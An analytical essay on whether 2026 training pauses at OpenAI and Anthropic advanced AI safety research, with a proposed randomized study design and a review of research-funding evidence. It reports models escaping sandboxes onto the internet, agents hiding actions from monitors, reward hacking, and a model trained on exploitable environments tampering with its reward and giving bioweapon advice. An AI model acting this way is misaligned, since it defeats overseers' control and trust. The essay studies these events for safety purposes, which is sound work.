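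The pause clearly put the repairs ahead of some of the risky work. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, with no fixed length. OpenAI's approach was roughly this, since each piece of paused work could resume once its environment met the new requirements, which guaranteed that the repairs came first.

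The halt also seems to have interrupted some safety research. OpenAI said it would move safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first, which suggests that some of it was waiting. Giving this work priority is a sensible way to limit such delays, which lasted years for the polyoma experiment in the 1970s.

OpenAI's hold on its largest RL run was closer to an attempt to learn about alignment. The company wanted to study how models behaved in smaller training runs before deciding whether the big one was safe. It later said it had restarted the big run on 28 August, which suggests the smaller runs had satisfied it, although nobody outside the company can tell how strong the evidence was. We also don't know when the run would otherwise have started, so we can't tell how much the hold delayed it.

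### Engineers who moved in April

Anthropic disclosed its own pauses on 31 August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes them alongside the transfer of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. A reader could easily assume that the pauses freed the engineers, or that the summer's incidents led to both the pauses and the transfer.

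The dates rule this out. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the transfers began in April, and most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs by early summer. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the July incidents after that. Anthropic moved the engineers because it had built a model that skilled attackers might want to steal, and because its staff were using so many autonomous agents that its older security methods couldn't keep up.

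In April, Anthropic stopped developing most new product features. This probably freed many of the engineers for security work and was therefore a mediator. Some researchers also moved out of pretraining and RL for a while, but Anthropic doesn't describe a general halt to either. So the company put a large number of people on security without a training pause, and they got a lot done. For example, they blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to its models.

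Anthropic admits that the spring effort overlooked evaluations, especially those that other organisations ran for it, which is where its models later got onto the internet. More staff had not found this gap, and it was the incidents that drew attention to it. More time might not have helped either, unless somebody had thought to check the evaluations.

During the August pause, Anthropic built a classifier that automatically detects and blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment and alerts a human. It made a second version for reinforcement learning, which it had to design so that training wouldn't teach models to avoid detection. It also moved risky tests to stronger sandboxes and ran automatic checks on records of recent internal evaluations. The checks found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox, although some models had exploited mistakes in how staff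 had configured it.

Anthropic could have searched old records without pausing. It could have built the classifiers too, but models would have gone on training and taking hacking tests without them. According to Axios, Anthropic said it had paused to gain time for monitoring and stronger sandboxes. Again, the claim is that the pause let safeguards come before further training and testing, and it is fairly convincing.

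Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the slowdowns were a good first step but too ad hoc, and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's September pause began after a research model got onto the internet through a configuration error. The company resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days later. It did not announce this until 23 October, so for about three weeks the public could not have known the pause was over.

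OpenAI spent the pause strengthening its defences and tested them by having teams of AI agents try to break out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of the results. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in services OpenAI runs. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

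One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much web software, and it could have let attackers run code on other people's computers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that somebody had corrected the underlying mistake in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but no new version had been released. Brotli's maintainers released updated versions after OpenAI reported the flaw. The updates were useful to many people outside OpenAI, most of whom have nothing to do with AI safety.

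The testing probably didn't need a pause. On 18 August, a month before the September incident, OpenAI was already investing in using its models to continuously attack its own defences. By 18 November it was routinely having teams of its strongest models try to escape, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and training had resumed weeks earlier. The incident may have made the September tests larger or more urgent. The pause kept models from training while engineers fixed known holes in the defences.

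METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found similar problems without any such halt. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards it actually used, but they had not verified this when they published their findings in October.

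This security work also weakens Amodei's claim that extra time would have meant little in 2023. Much of what the companies did in August and September was ordinary engineering, such as isolating computers, limiting access and recording network activity. Engineers could have done a good deal of it in 2023, although they couldn't have used the AI models of the time to hunt for obscure flaws. The companies might not have chosen to do it then, however, because no model had yet broken out of containment.

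### What researchers learned about alignment

A sandbox limits what a badly behaved model can reach, but alignment researchers want to know why it behaves badly. The companies' accounts of their pauses contain much more about sandboxes than about the causes of bad behavior. The most interesting alignment findings in Anthropic's account came from work that had started before August, and some of that work depended on training going ahead.

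In February, for example, Anthropic was using RL to train a model called Mythos Preview. Staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that hadn't mentioned a reviewer. It was also getting more reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Both are signs of reward hacking, which means getting a good score without properly doing the task. Anthropic threw away three days of training, changed the environments and continued from an earlier version of the model. Staff could not have noticed these problems if the model hadn't been training.

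By spring, engineers were creating reinforcement learning (RL) environments faster than Anthropic could check them. The company also discovered that it had accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, which might teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April it stopped all changes to its RL environments for about a month, rebuilt its review system and asked the environments' creators to test and repair them. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using and removed those until they were fixed.

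This freeze is probably the best example from 2026 of a pause helping people learn something. Suppose engineers produce 100 environments a week and reviewers can check 80. After ten weeks, 200 are waiting. If the engineers stop making new ones, the reviewers can clear the backlog in two and a half weeks. Anthropic could instead hire enough reviewers to check 120 a week, but clearing the backlog would then take ten weeks, and unchecked environments might get into training in the meantime.

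The new review system mattered because without some other change, the backlog would have started growing again after the freeze. The freeze covered only changes to environments, and Anthropic doesn't describe a halt to training on the existing ones. It was therefore less disruptive than a training pause, and it was unrelated to the July incidents. The effort wasn't completely successful, since human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

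In August, Anthropic reported an experiment to see what would happen without such checks. Its researchers trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. Models had exploited some of these environments in earlier training runs, and others had failed quality reviews. The researchers then put the model through simulated situations, some of which resembled that summer's incidents. Another AI model simulated the results of the tested model's actions, so they couldn't do any real damage.

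The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems. It would also tamper with its own reward, and would give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy the scorer. The model before its extra training and several models that Anthropic had released all behaved less badly in the same hacking simulations.

Because the comparison is with an earlier version of the same model, the extra training is the likely cause of the difference. This doesn't show that reward hacking caused the real incidents, since training on 80 bad environments in a row is much more concentrated exposure than training on a few of them among many good ones. Anthropic thinks cheating during training was at least partly responsible for the incidents, but not that it was the only cause.

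Anthropic's August pause seems unlikely to have been necessary for this result. The environments came from earlier training runs and reviews, perhaps including the April freeze. The researchers based some of the test scenarios on the incidents, drawing partly on details that OpenAI had made public. The pause may have freed some computing power or researchers' time, although Anthropic doesn't mention this. A strict halt to RL would have prevented the experiment, because the researchers had to train a model to do it.

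### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's delay of pretraining looks like a better test because it didn't follow directly from an accident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should slow down, though he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". If, as he says, no incident prompted the delay, that at least partly removes one confounder.

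The staff transfers are another confounder, and a large one. Mathur reports that the first few dozen people came mainly from the teams for RL, pretraining and inference (running finished models), and that the 100 or more who followed included some of the company's senior technical leaders. If Anthropic learns a lot about safety by January, we expect much of that knowledge to come from these people.

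The delay may have freed some of them, but it doesn't explain the transfers from the inference teams well, and Anthropic had shown in April that it could move about 150 engineers without delaying pretraining. If the pretraining staff return to their old jobs as soon as the run begins in January, the delay probably helped make them available. If they stay in safety work, management probably wanted them there regardless.

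Some of the results Anthropic announced can't be due to the delay. Amodei said in his announcement that the company had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The whole industry was also finding many more flaws because AI had become good at looking for them. We don't know how many of the 18,000 were serious.

The delay could help more with unfinished work. Anthropic is improving its pretraining data to make models better aligned, and if the run had begun in November, the next model would have trained on the older data. It is also building more secure clusters so that hackers can't steal its most sensitive models, and this work is worth finishing before the next model exists.

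### Six weeks or three days

The value of this depends on how long the delay postpones dangerous capabilities. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic is continuing research and development on a smaller scale. Its researchers can therefore keep looking for better training methods and use them when the big run starts in January.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that the six-week pause produces a median effective delay of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of its length. He and his colleagues think this estimate is slightly too low.

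If Anthropic's safety researchers normally produce one important finding a week, the delay gives them time for less than half an additional finding before the dangerous step. By the break-even formula given earlier, the company would lose this gain if the pause reduced safety research by more than about 7 per cent for six weeks. Such a reduction seems unlikely here, since the company is adding people to safety research, but a long pause that produces a short delay leaves little room for error.

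We can also compare the delay with the staff transfers. If 100 people who would otherwise have done other work each spend the six weeks on safety, they contribute 600 person-weeks. Three extra days would add as much only if Anthropic already had 1,400 people working on safety. Newcomers are usually less productive than experienced safety researchers, though. If they achieve only a fifth as much, the delay would match their contribution with 280 people already in place. The transfers may also last much longer than six weeks.

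Lifland's estimate comes from a forecasting model, and nobody can check it against what would have happened without the delay. He also favours a far longer, international slowdown, so he did not expect six weeks to be enough. The result still looks plausible, because most of a company's progress towards dangerous capabilities may come from research it is still doing, and a rival that hasn't paused might reach them first anyway.

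Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. That is a fair measure of Anthropic's commercial risk, but a company can give up a good part of its lead over competitors without delaying the first dangerous system by much.

A short delay matters even less as AI development speeds up. KTVU reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. If a dangerous step that was two years away is now one year away, safety researchers have to work twice as fast to know as much when it comes, and an extra three days hardly helps. AI tools might speed up safety research too, and METR's researchers think AI itself explains much of the faster progress, but nobody has shown that safety research is speeding up by as much.

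OpenAI's September pause may have been more effective than its 11-day length suggests, because it stopped internal use of frontier models as well as training, and researchers increasingly rely on such models to build the next ones. Nobody has published an estimate of the delay it caused. If, for illustration, even a third of the 11 days became real delay, the total would be nearly four days, more than the estimated delay from Anthropic's six-week pause.

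### Two weeks with the newest model

In November Anthropic announced another measure that received less attention. After training any model that advances the frontier of AI capabilities, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using the model for research to make AI more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates for these waiting periods are much larger than his estimate for the pretraining delay.

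| Measure | Stated length | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Proposed legal waiting period | 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A two-week waiting period can cause a four-week delay because it applies to each successive model. A model that reaches capability research late delays the next model, which then has its own waiting period. The estimates depend on companies continuing to observe these waiting periods throughout a time of very rapid progress. For the 60-to-90-day version, Lifland also generously assumes that the rule applies to every small improvement in a model from January 2027. Anthropic has only promised to try its version as an experiment.

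The waiting period also avoids the problem that the opponent of a pause raised in 2023, that researchers would have nothing new to study. Once Anthropic has cleared a model for internal use, the waiting period doesn't apply to security, alignment and safety work, so safety researchers could spend up to two weeks studying the newest model before anyone uses it to build a better one. If Amodei is right that current models are full of insight, the researchers should learn noticeably more in that time than they would from two more weeks with the previous model.

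## What a convincing study would need

If Anthropic's safety researchers make important discoveries during the new 14-day waiting periods, it will be hard to say whether the waiting periods made the difference, because the company has also moved more than 100 people to safety work and the whole industry has been alarmed since July. To separate these causes, someone would have to start recording who is working on what, and why, before a pause begins, because this is very hard to work out afterwards.

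Suppose four AI companies wanted to find out how much safety knowledge a pause produces, and each agreed to stop its riskiest training for six weeks at some point in the same year.

### Designing the pauses

The companies could draw lots in January for the dates of their pauses. They should not let accidents decide, because a break-in by an AI model would send researchers looking for the flaw behind it whether or not training stopped. A lottery is also better than letting managers choose the dates, even if no incident prompts the choice. Anthropic's managers, for example, chose their November delay after months of bad news. Researchers who know the date may still save experiments for the pause or rush to finish them beforehand, so the study should count findings from the day of the draw.

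To rule out money as the explanation, the companies would have to keep safety staff and budgets constant, or log every change. Keeping them constant would isolate the effect of paused time alone, while logging changes would let companies behave naturally, so the study could also count staff who joined because of the pause. The log should record hours worked and computing power used, since it is hard to tell from a job title what somebody did that month. It should also record why people moved. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* warns that a funder may be able to spot laboratories that are about to become more productive and send them money. A manager could similarly move staff to the safety project closest to succeeding, which would make the extra staff look like the cause of its success.

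Each company should also publish a research plan before the draw. The plan would list the safety projects already under way or funded, with forecasts of which ones researchers would finish without a pause, and when. This would help account for findings that were coming anyway and prevent a company from choosing afterwards which results to credit to the pause. Companies won't want to publish their security weaknesses, but they could give that part of the plan to an outside evaluator to release later.

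Staggering the pauses removes the effect of anything else that changed for all the companies at the same time. If a new AI tool made every safety researcher faster from March, a company that paused in March would appear to have gained a lot from pausing. But the three that hadn't paused would have gained too, and a difference-in-differences comparison would subtract their gain. Medical researchers do something similar when hospitals adopt a new treatment in random order.

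Four companies are very few, though. They can pause in 24 different orders, so the results would fit the actual order best by chance one time in 24. With three companies, the chance is one in six. The companies also read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. If a paused company publishes a useful method and its rivals adopt it, they all improve, and the pause appears to have had less effect than it did.

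### Judging the findings

After a frightening incident, people may call something a safety finding that they would otherwise have called a bug fix. Companies also want their pauses to look productive. Outside judges should therefore rate the findings in random order, without knowing when anyone made them. An editor would first have to remove dates and model names, but judges will still be able to date some findings, because they only make sense for a model that didn't exist before a certain month. To check how well the blinding worked, the study can ask judges to guess whether each finding came from a pause. If they guess no better than chance, knowledge of the timing is unlikely to have biased their ratings.

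Finally, the study needs both the milestone measure and the calendar measure to tell whether a pause produced extra findings or only changed the order of events.

The companies should define the milestone in advance by what a model can do, such as escaping from a standard test sandbox in half of its attempts. They shouldn't define it by a model's name, because they can change what they release under that name. The choice of milestone also matters because a laboratory can fall a year behind at one level of capability and catch up by the next. For this reason, Gan measures delay separately at every level and takes the largest, which is the right measure for someone worried about a rival overtaking. For safety knowledge, the delay at the dangerous level matters most, and it could be much smaller than the largest.

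The study has to estimate when the milestone would have come without the pause, using forecasts and the progress of the companies that hadn't paused yet. Because nobody can observe that date, it is the least certain number in the design.

### What each explanation predicts

With these records, the explanations for a gain in safety knowledge would make different predictions.

| Main cause of the gain | What we should see | What would count against it |
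|---|---|---|
| Paused time | With funding constant, researchers know more at the milestone the longer the effective delay | Long delays leave them no better informed at the milestone than short ones |
| Attention | Equally alarmed groups that did not pause gain as much | Paused groups gain clearly more on the same budgets |
| Money | Output follows budgets, with or without a pause | Output rises while budgets stay the same |
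| Research already under way | Findings match the published plan and arrive when forecasters expected | Important findings appear that nobody had planned |

Suppose two of the companies have similar safety teams, each producing a finding a week. One company's pause delays the milestone by three days and the other's by 30. If time matters, the longer pause should add about four more findings before the milestone than the shorter one. If it doesn't, perhaps the second company's researchers couldn't do much while training was off. The second company doesn't need to be ahead on the calendar measure, because paused time can help without making research faster.

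Attention is the hardest of these causes to hold equal because there is no good way to measure alarm. Two companies may read the same news about a break-in, but the company whose model did it will be more worried. Staggering the pauses by lottery helps, since a company's place in the order then doesn't depend on how worried its staff are.

The explanations can all be partly true. An alarmed company might hire more people, whose work then makes each extra day of delay more valuable. The study would need enough findings to estimate how much each cause contributes.

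### Nearly six years of pauses

Suppose a field normally produces 4 safety findings a month, and pauses raise this by 25 per cent, to 5. By convention, researchers want at most a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. If they count for *T* months during pauses and *T* months of normal work, they need approximately

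T = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₀ + r₁) / (r₁ − r₀)²

Here *r*₀ is the normal monthly rate and *r*₁ is the rate during pauses. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit and 0.84 from the 80 per cent requirement. The sum *r*₀ + *r*₁ accounts for chance variation in the monthly counts. The denominator is the square of the effect, so an effect half as large takes roughly four times as long to detect.

With rates of 4 and 5, this gives 7.84 × 9 / 1, or about 71 months, so the researchers would need nearly six years of normal work and nearly six years of pauses. Larger effects would take much less time to detect.

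| Rise during pauses | Months needed of each | Findings in normal months | Findings in pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 71 | About 280 | About 350 |
| 50% | 20 | About 80 | About 120 |
| 100% | 6 | About 24 | About 47 |

The formula assumes that findings arrive independently, which makes the variance of a count equal to its average. Safety findings probably don't arrive independently, because a new method for looking inside models may lead to five papers within a couple of months. If such clusters make the variance twice the average, the researchers need twice as long, or nearly 12 years of each.

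A six-week pause yields about six findings at the normal rate and about seven if the rate rises by a quarter. It would take 51 such pauses to add up to 71 months. Good records of normal times would help, but even if researchers knew the normal rate exactly, they would still need about 34 months of pauses.

A single six-week pause could reveal only a very large effect. Even if researchers knew the normal rate exactly, they would need to see at least 12 findings to rule out luck by the usual standard. The rate would have to rise to more than two and a half times normal for them to have an 80 per cent chance of seeing that many.

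Even if defenders of pauses claim only that safety research continues while the dangerous step waits, not that it speeds up, somebody has to check that it did continue. Detecting a fall from 4 findings a month to 3 takes about 55 paused months and 55 unpaused months, so a company could lose a quarter of its safety output during a six-week pause and nobody could tell from the count.

Counting something more common, such as security flaws, would give larger numbers. But flaws are even more likely to come in batches, because one person with a new scanner can find 300 in an afternoon.

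### Experiments on researchers' money

Nobody appears to have randomly assigned pauses to safety researchers. But economists have studied how scientists in general respond to more money and more time, and have found some ways to avoid simply comparing successful laboratories with unsuccessful ones.

The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren studied NIH grant applications from 1980 to 2000. According to *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*, they used a regression discontinuity design, comparing applicants who scored just well enough to win a grant with those who just missed. The two groups are nearly the same apart from the money, so the comparison is close to a lottery. *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020) reports that winning a grant led to about one additional publication over the next five years.

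Other studies found even less. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compared successful and unsuccessful applicants in Britain. After adjusting for differences between them, it found that the award had no significant effect on how much they published or how often they were cited, but a large effect on how much research money they received later. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* also found no effect on Russian medical researchers. When it combined the Russian results with studies from four other countries, it found a small effect, which it attributed to productive young scientists maturing rather than to the grants.

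These studies measure the effect of winning a particular competition, not the effect of having no money, because applicants who miss one grant often find another. They therefore don't show that money hardly matters. Studies of total budgets find larger effects. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016) cites an estimate that raising a laboratory's budget by 10 per cent increases its output of articles by 7.5 per cent. If that relationship held for larger increases, doubling a budget would produce about 70 per cent more articles.

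Late grants are closer to a pause. NIH sometimes takes months to renew a grant, for example because Congress hasn't agreed a budget. In *Science, interrupted*, Tham (2023) compared laboratories whose money arrived more than 30 days late with others paid on time. Among laboratories with only one major grant, the late group spent 52 per cent less over 16 months, starting three months before the old grant ran out. Laboratories with several grants kept their spending steady.

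Tham also looked for an effect on publications, but the estimates were too imprecise to show whether there was one. Halving a laboratory's spending is a large shock, and it was easy to see in monthly accounts but not in papers. A study of six-week pauses would have a worse sample-size problem, because it would be looking for a smaller effect with far fewer laboratories.

### Experiments on researchers' time

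There is less evidence about time, and most of it comes from hypothetical choices. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered American professors imaginary grants and randomly varied their size and length. A real experiment would have been too expensive, since the median grant at these universities was $300,000 over three years.

On average, the professors would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to have an extra year to spend the rest. They valued a 1 per cent larger grant nearly four times as much as a 1 per cent longer one. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, and made professors in general less concerned with speed. This mildly supports the idea that removing deadlines leads to more careful work, but grant length had no effect on whether they planned to make their research more accurate or reliable. All the effects were small. Changing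 a grant by 15 to 30 per cent altered the chance of choosing a given strategy by one or two percentage points.

Scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute have longer to work than NIH grantees and were more likely to produce high-impact papers. *In Research, Time is as Important as Money* cites this comparison when reporting that some people think a project's length predicts its results at least as well as its budget does. But Myers and Tham point out that the institute's grants are also larger and come with fewer restrictions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to time.

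Professors also seem to value time highly when it means more hours in the week, and much less when it means a later end date. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) asked professors how much salary they would give up for research money or for less administration. The median professor would pay 10 cents for an extra dollar of research funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administrative work. At those rates, an hour is worth about as much as $680 of research money.

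A pause gives safety researchers a later deadline, and Myers and Tham found that professors didn't value that kind of extra time much. But the professors were thinking about their own careers, and most could apply for another grant when the first one ended. None of them had to finish before somebody else did something dangerous, so their answers are better evidence about how to design grants than about how to prevent a catastrophe.

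### Trials with teams

AI companies could run a more relevant experiment without pausing anything. Suppose a company has many safety problems of similar difficulty and normally gives each one to four people for 12 weeks. It could randomly choose some teams to get 18 weeks and others to get two extra people for the usual 12 weeks. Either change raises the work available from 48 person-weeks to 72. The remaining teams would get neither, and outside judges would rate all the results without knowing how much time or how many people each team had.

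If the teams with more weeks did better than the teams with more people, hiring couldn't easily replace time. If the two did equally well, the company could get the same benefit by hiring. This would directly test how serial safety research is, at least over a few months, but it couldn't test Soares's claim that some pieces of the work take 25 years.

The teams given more time need a later deadline. Freeing people from meetings for 12 weeks would give them more hours to work in the same period, which is closer to adding staff.

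Such a trial needs fewer results than a study that counts findings, because judges can score each result. A company would need about 32 teams in each group to detect a difference of 0.7 standard deviations, which is the quality gap Hill and Stein found between the most and least promising proteins. It would need 63 in each group to detect a difference of 0.5. Most companies don't have that many safety teams, so several companies would have to take part, or each team would have to work on more than one problem.

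Testing several problems would also help account for differences between researchers. Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that a researcher at the 90th percentile of a major field is about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. They call their figures plausible upper bounds, and the range within one company is probably much narrower. Still, one brilliant researcher could easily decide the result of a small trial unless each team works under both sets of terms.

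### Evaluators' logs and advance forecasts

Outsiders who could keep the necessary records have begun working inside the companies. *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an October 2026 report by the broadcaster CNA, says that six METR employees received office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. OpenAI signed agreements with four groups in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, says that one of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months.

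These evaluators assess risks, but they could also record each month what training had stopped, how many people were working on safety, and what those people had found. METR already returns to the same subjects regularly. It published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November, after reviewing an earlier report in May. Apollo's four months would be too short on their own, because 4 findings a month would yield only about 16, and chance alone could easily make that 10 or 22.

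A log is much better than asking people afterwards. When Anthropic assessed the risks of AI automating its research, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR's own research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Staff who had just been through a pause would find it even harder to say what they would have achieved without one.

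The evaluators would need to be independent enough to report that a pause achieved nothing. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, from the technology site Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations and already had a business partnership with it.

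A study using forecasts could cost even less. Before a pause, outside experts would read the list of safety projects and estimate how likely each was to finish by a certain date, with and without the pause. Suppose they give each of ten projects a 60 per cent chance of finishing in time without a pause. It would be surprising if nine or more finished, since the chance of that is only about 5 per cent if the forecasts are right and the projects don't affect each other.

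Better results than forecast could also mean that the forecasters were too pessimistic, so they should make the same kind of forecast for months without a pause, when it can be checked against what happened. The forecasters also shouldn't be the people doing the work, who could make a pause look successful by predicting little progress and then finishing on schedule.

### Deciding before the evidence arrives

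One objection is that companies and governments can't wait six years, let alone 12, to find out whether pauses work. If Amodei is right that AI agents could become extremely dangerous within 6 to 12 months, they will have to decide whether to pause long before the results are in. Some of the requirements are also impractical in an emergency. For example, a company whose models have just broken into somebody else's computers should not keep training them until a lottery selects it to pause.

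This is a good objection to making pauses conditional on a study, but not to keeping records. A company that pauses after an accident can't choose a random date, but it can still log its staff and computing power, list the projects under way, ask forecasters what they expect, and give the results to outside judges. The evaluators are already in place, and a monthly log would take a small part of their time. Companies would have to show the evaluators some confidential plans, but they have already begun to do that.

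The records could be worth much more than they cost. Suppose a regulator in Gan's model wants to keep the danger below a fixed limit, and knows only that safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. A 12-month delay would keep the danger below the limit, but would cost customers 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. If better evidence showed that research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, a 7.5-month delay would be enough, and the cost would fall to 4.1 per cent. If the evidence couldn't rule out productivity below 0.57 times Gan's figure, no policy within the 12 months of delay that Gan allows would be sure to keep the danger below the limit.

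Those numbers come from an invented scenario, and a few logs wouldn't be enough to measure the productivity of safety research precisely. But companies paused parts of their work several times in 2026 and may well do so again. If nobody records a pause, the next decision will depend on the same guesses.
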